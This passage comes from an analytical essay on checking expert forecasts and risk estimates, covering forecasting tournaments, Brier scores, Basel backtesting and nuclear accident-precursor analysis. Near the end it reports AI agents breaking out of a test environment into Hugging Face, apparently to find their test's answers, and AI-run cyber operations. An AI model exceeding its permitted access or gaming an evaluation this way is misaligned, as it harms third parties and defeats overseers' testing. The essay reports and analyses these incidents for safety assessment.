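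The formula also shows why an institution should keep scheduled reviews even if it tracks signposts. Without them, the 40% of failures that no signpost catches would go uncorrected until something went badly enough wrong to force a change, as happened with BSE. But an institution that relies only on scheduled reviews can detect a change late. The data in the 2026 annual review end on 31 August, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, so an organisation using only the yearly figures would not see the rise until late 2027.

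It would make sense to give the scheduled review a different job from the triggers. The people who watch signposts can deal with the assumptions already on the list. A yearly meeting could review the list itself, especially for anything the past year's surprises had in common that nobody had written down.

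## Comparing expert forecasts with what happened

A list of assumptions can include only those that somebody has noticed. A record of forecasts can help reveal errors in the unnoticed ones. If events keep going further than experts predicted, the experts are probably wrong about something, even if nobody can yet say what.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock kept the best-known record of this kind. From the 1980s onwards, he asked hundreds of political experts for the probability of events such as a change of government or a war, then compared their forecasts with what happened. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did no better on average than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who explained most things with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas.

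Tetlock also asked the experts about their failed forecasts. Many replied that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that something unforeseeable had prevented it. Any of these excuses may be true on a given occasion, but an expert who needs one every time probably has a mistaken view of the world. Without a written record, nobody will notice how often an expert makes such excuses.

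### Questions with a clear answer

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that forecasting tournaments use questions that are specific, have a deadline and have an outcome anyone can verify. The sentence "AI may soon transform cyber crime" meets none of these criteria, so nobody can score it against what happened. "May" is compatible with any outcome, "soon" sets no deadline, and two honest judges could disagree about whether AI had "transformed" cyber crime.

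Precise triggers for reconsidering forecasts are hard to write, even for people who want them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, recommends concrete triggers. One of its examples is the point at which AI systems have "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Two companies could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether it had passed that point. To make the trigger usable, somebody would have to list the research tasks, define what counts as automating one, and name the person who decides.

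If nobody can agree on a definition, question writers can name a judge instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Naming Bostrom gives the question a definite answer, but it also makes the question partly a forecast about what Bostrom will say.

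The record of a forecast has to include the exact wording of the question, because small differences in wording change the answers a great deal. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to take another 69 years. Different framings of the same definition moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

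Precise questions also tend to be narrower than the decisions they are meant to inform. For example, a health ministry wants to know whether AI will make attacks on hospitals much more common, while forecasters in a tournament can estimate how likely a model is to pass a certain hacking test by March. The problem is worst for the most extreme risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to these risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

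### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events they give a 70% chance, about 70% should happen.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose a serious attack hits a hospital network in 30% of months. An adviser who says "30%" every month is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell the hospitals when to put extra staff on duty. A better adviser would say 80% before some months and 5% before others, and attacks would occur in about 80% of the first group and 5% of the second.

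The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes both qualities into account:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

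| Event | Happened? | Adviser A | Squared error | Adviser B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 4 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 5 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.132 | | 0.164 |

Both advisers favored the correct outcome for four of the five events. B's forecasts for those four were almost perfect, but he has the worse score because he was confident in the wrong outcome for the fifth.

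An adviser can't expect to improve her Brier score, where lower is better, by stating a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes that an event has a 30% chance and states a probability p, her expected score is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². That is 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 0%. So she has no reason to report an unwelcome risk as zero, as long as she cares more about her score than about pleasing the minister.

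Scores are comparable only when forecasters answered the same questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on one set of questions. Superforecasters are people who consistently beat their peers in tournaments. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison. Adviser A's score of 0.132 is far worse than both, possibly only because adviser A answered harder questions.

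Early rankings can also change quickly. On a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one of them did. An institution that ranks its advisers after a few outcomes should expect similar reversals.

### A run of errors in one direction

Experts often forecast a quantity by giving a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. If their medians are calibrated, about half of all outcomes will be higher. Suppose an institution has ten such forecasts of AI test scores, and nine or more of the results are above their medians. If the medians were calibrated and the questions independent, all 1,024 patterns of high and low results would be equally likely. Ten of them have exactly nine high results and one has ten, so the chance of nine or more would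 be 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the experts probably share some belief that makes their forecasts too low.

However, the test often misses outdated beliefs. If 70% of results now exceed the experts' medians, at least nine of ten results will be high only 15% of the time. With 40 independent questions, an institution could treat 28 or more high results as a warning. It would then raise a false alarm just under 1% of the time and catch more than half of the groups whose beliefs are this outdated.

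AI benchmark results are far from independent, because the same few models are tested on all of them and one advance in training can raise most of the scores together. In a standard statistical model of this, each result depends partly on a factor common to all ten, and everything follows a normal distribution. If any two results have a correlation of 0.5, and every median forecast is perfectly calibrated, then every count of results above the median forecast, from zero to ten, is equally likely. The chance of nine or more is 2/11, or about 18%. Good forecasters would therefore see such a run fairly often, so it is weaker evidence against the experts than it would be if the results were independent.

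If nobody could have foreseen the single advance in training that made these forecasts too low, the experts may deserve as much trust as before. But their remaining forecasts predate that advance and are probably too low as well, so a ministry should ask for new ones. To judge the experts themselves, it needs questions whose answers depend on different things, such as laboratory experiments, counts of incidents and the number of firms that adopt AI, preferably spread over several years.

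### How bank supervisors count errors

Bank supervisors turned the same idea into a fixed rule. A bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses. Every day the model produces a value-at-risk figure, a loss the bank should stay within on 99 days out of 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

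The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, sorts the results into three zones by number of exceptions: green for up to four, amber (yellow in older versions) for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The multiplier that helps set the bank's capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises in steps from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. A day on which the bank can't calculate the figures counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving days out.

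The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows why no single cut-off works well, although one would be simpler. It compares an accurate model with one that covers only 97% of days and so has three times as many exceptions as it should.

| Reject the model at | Accurate models wrongly rejected | 97% models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 12.8% |
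| 7 or more | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 77.9% |

A strict cut-off penalizes many good models, while a lenient one passes most bad ones. Results in the amber zone could come from either a good or a bad model, so the supervisor asks questions before reaching a conclusion. Under the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, an older version of the text, a bank in this zone had to show that its model was sound to avoid a higher capital requirement.

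These percentages also assume that each day's result is independent of the next. The older text acknowledges that a sudden change in the markets could give an accurate model many exceptions for the same reason, in which case a supervisor might simply have the bank update its model quickly. The Committee would accept this excuse only in "the most extraordinary circumstances", presumably because every bank in the red zone would have a reason to offer it. AI forecasters have the same excuse whenever a new training method surprises everyone, and an institution should be about as reluctant as the Committee to accept it a second time.

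The Basel rule stands, but the newer framework around it has been slow to take effect. Governments have to put Basel standards into their own law, and the EU has repeatedly postponed the new market-risk rules. Banks there must apply the older framework until 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date*. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted further relief for the following three years, which will take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes this relief as temporary adjustments to the new rules, while Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* calls it a delay. The UK has decided to postpone its new requirements for internal models until 2028 and let banks keep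 their existing models until then, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional Provision Regulations 2026* (2026).

The count of exceptions predates these disputes. The earlier Basel text has the same boundaries between zones, though different penalties, and the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required a quarterly count over the preceding 250 business days. A bigger threat to the rule's usefulness is that banks may stop using their own models, which would leave supervisors with little to test. Bautzer (2026) reports in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the June relief has done little to encourage banks in Europe to use their own models.

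An institution that relies on AI experts could copy the zones and the shifting burden of proof, but not the 99% level. A bank gets about 250 results a year, one for each trading day, while an expert who makes one forecast a year at that level would need 250 years to build up the same record. Medians are much more informative when outcomes are scarce, because about half of outcomes should fall on each side of an accurate median, which is often enough to count.

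### AI progress that experts underestimated

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest scored test of AI forecasts so far, a tournament held in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. Four of those 38 concern AI benchmarks: the MATH set of competition problems, the MMLU exam covering many academic subjects, the QuALITY test of reading long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

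| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than an even chance. If the four questions were independent, the chance of all four results happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts', a ratio of 65 to one in the experts' favor. But progress in the same models drove all four results. If the results were instead as correlated as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest single probability, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts' advantage would then shrink to less than four to one. The superforecasters did worse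 on AI in either case, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how correlated the results were.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the overall score hid a large error on AI that the superforecasters made up for on other subjects. The participants were not simply cautious about technology, since both groups were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. An institution should score its advisers separately on each subject. The older Basel guidance recommends the same for banks, because a problem in the total may come from a single trading unit.

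Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts helped considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, a ministry that pays for expert forecasts should ask for a trend line alongside them, since one costs almost nothing to produce.

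Forecasts in a later study were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would beat the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. Most expected this after 2030, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, which helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

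When a forecast only a few months old turns out to be wrong by five years or more, new developments are unlikely to explain the error. The experts may not have known what existing models could do. If so, the forecast was already wrong when it was issued, and testing the best models at the time of the survey would have helped more than reviewing the forecast later.

In 2026 the institute concluded from newer benchmark results that the median expert was still underestimating progress. Parry, Williams and colleagues also note in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that benchmark performance has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Most of these results concern closely related tests, so there are fewer independent failures than there seem to be. But the results span several years and different groups of forecasters, so a single piece of bad luck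 is unlikely to explain them.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts have erred in the other direction. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress had been slower than in the scenario, although many of its descriptions had proved accurate. The predictions were specific enough to grade, though people may be generous when grading their own work.

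Progress can be slower than one forecast predicted and still faster than most experts expected. Evidence that progress fell short of *AI 2027* therefore doesn't vindicate an expert who expected the virology result after 2030. A delay also doesn't mean that the forecast events won't happen. If progress runs at two thirds of the expected pace, something that *AI 2027* predicted would take two years takes three, which may still be sooner than a government has planned for.

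Forecasts of AGI on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, are harder to interpret because AGI, as the site defines it, has not arrived, so nobody can score them yet. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's estimate of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025. The estimate later lengthened somewhat.

Forecasters who move a date later aren't necessarily admitting an error either. Suppose they think AGI, if it hasn't yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year, and that this chance makes the median wait five years. If a year passes without AGI, the median wait is still five years, so the median date moves a year later even though nobody has changed their mind. Only a shift greater than the time elapsed shows that forecasters now expect slower progress.

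When forecasters move a predicted date earlier and the event still hasn't happened, they have changed their minds. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart. One big revision may be a sensible response to news. But forecasters who repeatedly revise in the same direction are reacting too slowly, because if they could predict the direction of their next revision, they should already have made it. An institution can watch for this pattern years before the outcome of any forecast is known.

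The clearest overestimate concerns a laboratory experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks related to building a virus, with little instruction. About half, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the others also had mid-2025 AI models, some without their usual safeguards. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people would complete all three tasks.

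| Group of novices | Median forecast | Superforecasters | Virologists | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. If the two groups were about the same size, there were roughly five successes without AI and four with it. Results this small can rule out the effect the virologists expected, but not a modest benefit, and newer models may do better.

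The superforecasters, whose forecasts of AI benchmarks had been the least accurate in the 2022 tournament, were the most accurate here, and the people who knew most about viruses were the least accurate. Neither group's record justifies always trusting its forecasts over the other's.

### From errors about capability to errors about harm

It is tempting to reason that experts who underestimated AI's abilities must also be underestimating its dangers. To see what this assumes, it helps to split an estimate of catastrophe into parts:

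P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe, given the capability) + P(no capability) × P(catastrophe, without it)

A missed benchmark forecast is evidence about the first probability, but only weak evidence about the two conditional ones, which also depend on attackers and defences.

The 2025 biology study asked about some of these parts separately. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test by early 2026. Once o3 had done so, the experts' answers implied the higher figure, and a ministry that kept quoting 0.3% was using an outdated estimate even though the study had already provided its replacement.

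However, nobody has shown that the 1.5% figure is right. It depends on the experts' belief that success on the virology test would make real attacks more likely, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt how strong that link is. The same generation of models that outscored virologists on the test gave novices no measurable help with laboratory work. Tacit skill, such as knowing by feel when something has gone wrong, may matter more than the experts assumed. But the trial tested beginners, and a trained biologist with bad intentions might get much more from the same advice.

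Two errors in opposite directions can produce the right overall estimate. Suppose an expert gives a capability a 20% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. Ignoring other causes, the overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.2%. If the capability then arrives but the true chance that it leads to catastrophe is only 0.2%, the original estimate was right although both inputs were wrong by a factor of five. Correcting only the capability forecast would make the estimate worse by raising it to 1%.

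The available data show hardly any connection between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between the two were all close to zero. The 15 forecasters whose predictions of the laboratory trial proved most accurate had given a median risk of 0.18% for a major outbreak in 2028, against 0.3% for the whole group. That gap is small compared with the disagreement within the group, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. A forecaster's record on benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to their views about catastrophe.

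Near-zero correlations from 38 questions don't rule out a connection. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and some concern effects on the economy and society, which are closer to harm than test scores are. It is also reasonable to expect that someone who repeatedly predicts AI capabilities too late will predict any dangers that depend on them too late as well. But this concerns when the danger would begin, not how large it would be.

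An institution can find out which forecasting errors matter for an expert's risk estimate by asking conditional questions at the start, such as what the estimate would be if a model passed a particular test next month. If the estimate would barely change, a wrong forecast about that test gives little reason to revise it. If it would rise fivefold, as it did in the biology study, the institution knows in advance when to revise the estimate and what figure to use. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result of the trial, 26 of the 65 who responded lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, so for most of them a large error about laboratory skill had little effect on the risk estimate.

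Conditional questions also help when a warning changes what people do. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With better safeguards on AI models and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. If governments and companies adopt those measures and no epidemic follows, that is no evidence against the 1.25% estimate, because its conditions were not met. Even if they were met, ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence against it, since the chance of that is 88% at an annual risk of 1.25%.

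## Near misses as evidence about disasters that have not happened

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but people who model AI catastrophes have no such records, as Jackson and colleagues point out. These modelers cannot show that a model is valid until a catastrophe happens, and the model's purpose is to prevent one.

Participants in their workshop suggested some partial checks. Modellers can collect inputs from several groups of experts and see whether the same variables rank as most important each time. If the ranking changes with every group, the model is too unstable to guide anyone, though a stable model can still be wrong. Researchers can also test a single step by experiment, as the trial with novices in a virus laboratory did. Neither check covers every step from an AI model's abilities to a disaster.

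A near miss is an event that went part of the way to a disaster, so it is evidence of how likely that disaster is. Jackson and colleagues note that near misses in AI are poorly documented. By contrast, US nuclear regulators in the 1970s had thousands of reports of things going wrong at reactors, but they had no routine for working out how close each one had come to an accident.

### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

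In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a serious accident at a power reactor. Nobody had made such a calculation for such a complicated machine. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, found Rasmussen's method persuasive but wondered whether they dared to attempt the study, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

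The method used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Once the team had a probability for each small failure, it could multiply the probabilities along every path that ended in a melted core and add up the results. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 after taking over the work, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

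Its executive summary compared nuclear accidents with other hazards and estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. It also said it was significant that commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without melting any fuel. That record was weak evidence of a low accident rate. If accidents happen at a rate r per reactor-year, the chance of none in n reactor-years is e^(−rn). For 200 reactor-years, this is 99% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 and 67% at 1 in 500, so the clean record favoured the lower rate by only about 1.5 to one.

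The industry would have needed about 60,000 reactor-years without an accident to rule out rates above 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence. The 100 reactors that the study expected by 1980 would have taken 600 years to accumulate that many, so in practice the estimate was based only on the diagrams.

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if the analysts have allowed for failures with a shared cause. If each of two valves fails to open once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. In February 1973, staff at the Maine Yankee reactor found during a routine test that ice from a single storm had affected both valves meant to supply water to the emergency pumps. The ice kept one valve shut and stopped the other from opening fully. The minutes of the regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS, 1983) reproduce the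 record.

### A review that found the figure unreliable

Morris Udall, a member of Congress, had misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group reported in September 1978 that the method was the best available but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The data were often inadequate, the study team had no way to quantify shared causes of failure, and some of its statistics were questionable. The summary gave readers more confidence in the figures, and a more favourable view of reactors, than the study justified.

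A careful reviewer could have found these faults in 1975, so the study's claim to precision was mistaken when issued, not outdated. Rereading the study was enough to show that its probabilities were unreliable, but the Lewis group could not tell whether they were too high or too low. Finding that out required evidence from working reactors.

The commission accepted the findings on 18 January 1979. Its chairman told Congress that the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commissioners told their staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study and to attach it to every future copy. The staff also had to find out which licensing decisions had relied on the study's estimates, so that the commissioners could judge whether that reliance was still justified. Institutions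 easily forget this step, which leaves decisions based on a withdrawn number in force.

The commission had withdrawn one number without replacing it. Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators, and a relief valve stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve while the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

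Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same designer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency water. After about 20 minutes one of them realised what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so there was little heat to remove. Early in 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his colleagues that the same sequence at high power might damage the fuel, and he proposed new instructions for operators. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that this warning never reached the plant's operators.

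### What one accident says about the rate

Bayes' rule, used earlier to compare two advisers after an attack on a hospital, can also be used to compare two accident rates. The calculation depends on how much operating experience the accident occurred in. According to ACRS, the reactors in the regulator's later study ran for 432 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979.

| What happened in 432 reactor-years | Chance at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 500 | Ratio |
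|---|---|---|---|
| At least one accident | 2.1% | 58% | 27 to 1 |
| Exactly one accident | 2.1% | 36% | 17 to 1 |

The second row is better to use because it accounts for the absence of a second accident. Suppose an official was 90% sure of the lower rate at the start of the period and thought 1 in 500 was the only alternative. By the end of 1979, that confidence should have fallen to about a third.

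The rate of 1 in 500 is close to the observed rate of one accident in 432 reactor-years, so it fits the data almost as well as any rate could. The accident favors a rate of 1 in 5,000 over 1 in 20,000 by less than four to one. One accident is therefore good evidence that 1 in 20,000 was too low, but it leaves a wide range of higher rates open. This evidence is also available only after an accident has happened.

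### From an event report to a probability

The Lewis group had recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to precursors, events that could form part of a path to an accident. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recounts that the regulator set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island. The programme's first report came out three years later.

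For *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports that power companies had filed on events at their reactors from 1969 to 1979. They selected 529 for detailed study and classed 169 of those as precursors. For each precursor, they estimated the probability that it would have led to severe core damage, given that it happened as it did.

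The calculation depended on whether an accident sequence had begun. If a plant had lost its outside power supply, for example, analysts used the event tree for that situation and multiplied the probabilities that the remaining safety systems would fail. If a test had found a broken safety system on an otherwise normal day, they also multiplied by the chance that the plant would have needed the system while it was broken.

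The frozen valves at Maine Yankee belong to the latter group, because the plant would have needed them only if its cooling system had leaked. The analysts put the chance of a small leak at about 0.8% per year for this type of reactor and counted the valves as out of action for 360 hours. The chance of a leak in that time is about 0.03%, and the chance of core damage is lower still, because other equipment or quick repairs might have saved the core. Even this estimate is open to dispute, because the record dates the ice storm to the day of the test. If the valves had been frozen for only one day, the chance of a leak in that time would be 15 times smaller.

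Of the 169 precursors, 52 had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. Three Mile Island counted as 1, because the damage had happened. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which burned the cables that controlled much of the safety equipment, counted as 0.4. An incident in 1978 at Rancho Seco in California, where a light bulb caused the reactor to lose much of its instrumentation, counted as 0.25. The other 49 added up to about 0.3. Dividing the total by the experience gives a rate:

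core damage per reactor-year = Σ pᵢ / reactor-years = (1 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.3) / 432 ≈ 0.0045

Minarick and Kukielka put the chance of severe core damage at between about 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. They gave a range partly because their event trees treated failures as independent when some were not. Their figures were 34 to 90 times the 1975 estimate, although that estimate was for core melts.

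For an institution that hopes to avoid an accident, the most useful estimate is the one that excludes Three Mile Island. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco both came before it, and those two near misses alone add up to 0.65 of an accident. Dividing by the full 432 reactor-years gives a rate of about 1 in 660, or 30 times the 1975 figure. If the probabilities assigned to both near misses were three times too high, the rate would still be ten times the 1975 figure. An analyst who did this calculation at the end of 1978 could have told the commission that the 1975 figure was probably too low, which the Lewis group could not do.

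### Why the industry objected

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created after Three Mile Island, replied within months that the estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an internal memorandum by the regulator's research director (Minogue, 1983), gives INPO's reasons.

Some of INPO's adjustments don't hold up. It extended the count of reactor-years into 1982 but did not add the precursors from the extra years, which would lower any rate. It also allowed for repairs that plants had made since the accidents, which makes sense for estimating future risk but not for the disputed figure, which covered 1969 to 1979. INPO's figure was a thirtieth of the original estimate. At that rate, the chance of any severe accident in that period would have been 6% at most, and Three Mile Island would have been very bad luck.

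INPO had a stronger case when it objected that the event trees were too general to describe real plants and that the analysts underestimated operators' ability to improvise. The analysts had multiplied a failure by 0.1 if someone could easily fix it from the control room, by 0.5 if someone could fix it at the equipment, and by 1 if a quick repair was impossible. INPO changed some of the 1s to 0.1 or even 0.01, so a single judgement about how an operator would respond could change a precursor's weight a hundredfold.

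The Browns Ferry fire shows why both sides had a case. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reproduces an account in which the water stayed at least 1.22 metres above the fuel and the operators had several other pumps they could have used. A reader could reasonably think 0.4 too high for this event. But the fire had disabled the equipment meant to make improvisation unnecessary. Basin's team, who worked for the same firm as Minarick and Kukielka, concluded that the method was good enough to rank precursors but that nobody should treat the industry-wide rate as accurate.

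After these reviews the analysts lowered their estimate by about a quarter, to between 1 in 770 and 1 in 290. Minogue considered the overall rate the programme's least reliable result and the list of important events its most reliable. He noted that without the three largest events, the results were not inconsistent with the average of about 1 in 3,300 from the risk studies of individual plants. Most of the dispute was therefore about how much weight to give those three events.

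The regulator's staff gave similar reassurance. When the report came out, Novak told the board handling Rancho Seco's licence, in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, that mandatory plant changes should deal with about 85% of the risk in the study. The three largest events make up 85% of the total, so the reassurance seems to depend on the changes having removed those risks entirely. It also depends on no different failure of the same size taking their place.

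Reactors seem to have become safer. A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1 in 4,000, and the published version, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, also found a lower rate than before. The evidence was limited, because only eight events in those two years exceeded 1 in 1,000. Minogue warned that both the precursor estimates and the plants' own risk studies were "subject to obsolescence", because they described reactors that engineers had since modified.

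The programme also missed the most important near miss, a stuck valve at Davis-Besse that was the closest forerunner of Three Mile Island. The analysts already knew what had happened at Three Mile Island, but their first report did not rate the Davis-Besse event as significant because the plant's event report gave too little detail about how the operators had cut back the emergency water. They did rank a failed pump test that took place at the same plant less than three months later among the most serious events in the period.

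### The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Analysts can ask the same questions about an AI incident: which barrier failed, what still prevented a disaster, and how often the same situation arises.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an accident sequence had begun. The breach contradicted the assumption that a test of dangerous abilities stays inside the test environment, and so measures a danger without creating one. Much guidance on frontier models depends on that assumption, because it asks developers to test such abilities thoroughly and often. The agents' aim seems to have partly limited the harm, since they were apparently looking for the answers to their test. A safety analyst shouldn't treat that aim as a strong barrier, because agents with a different task could have had a different one.

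AISI's runs on simulated networks are more like the frozen valves. Nobody was under attack, but a test showed that a barrier people had relied on, the inability of AI models to take over a well-protected network alone, was gone. To estimate the risk from this result, an analyst would have to multiply it by the chance that a capable attacker gets such a model without its safeguards and by the chance that the target's defenders fail to stop the attack, neither of which the runs measured. Treating the runs as near misses therefore overstates the danger, though they still count as a failed test even if the networks were simulated.

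The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 contradicted the assumption that a large operation needs skilled people to do most of the work. Some organisations did lose data, so the campaign was a near miss only with respect to something worse, such as an equally automated attack by a group that wanted to destroy systems instead of copying files.

Adding these events up as the nuclear analysts did would be a mistake. Their calculation needed a number of reactor-years, and AI has no agreed equivalent. The hours that agents spend running with access to outside tools might serve, but only the companies know that figure. Each event's weight, the chance that it would have become a catastrophe, would be even harder to estimate. Nuclear engineers had failure data on pumps and valves and still disagreed by a factor of thirty. Two AI experts could put the chance for the Hugging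 Face breach at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and nobody has the data to settle it. For now, AI analysts can pick out the serious events and say what each one disproved, which is the part of the job that Minogue trusted most.

### What people need before they will report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

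The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a confidential reporting scheme in 1976. It asked NASA to run the scheme because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot or air traffic controller sends NASA a description of what happened. NASA's analysts may call for details, then remove the names and send warnings to anyone who could face the same hazard. If the person reports within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

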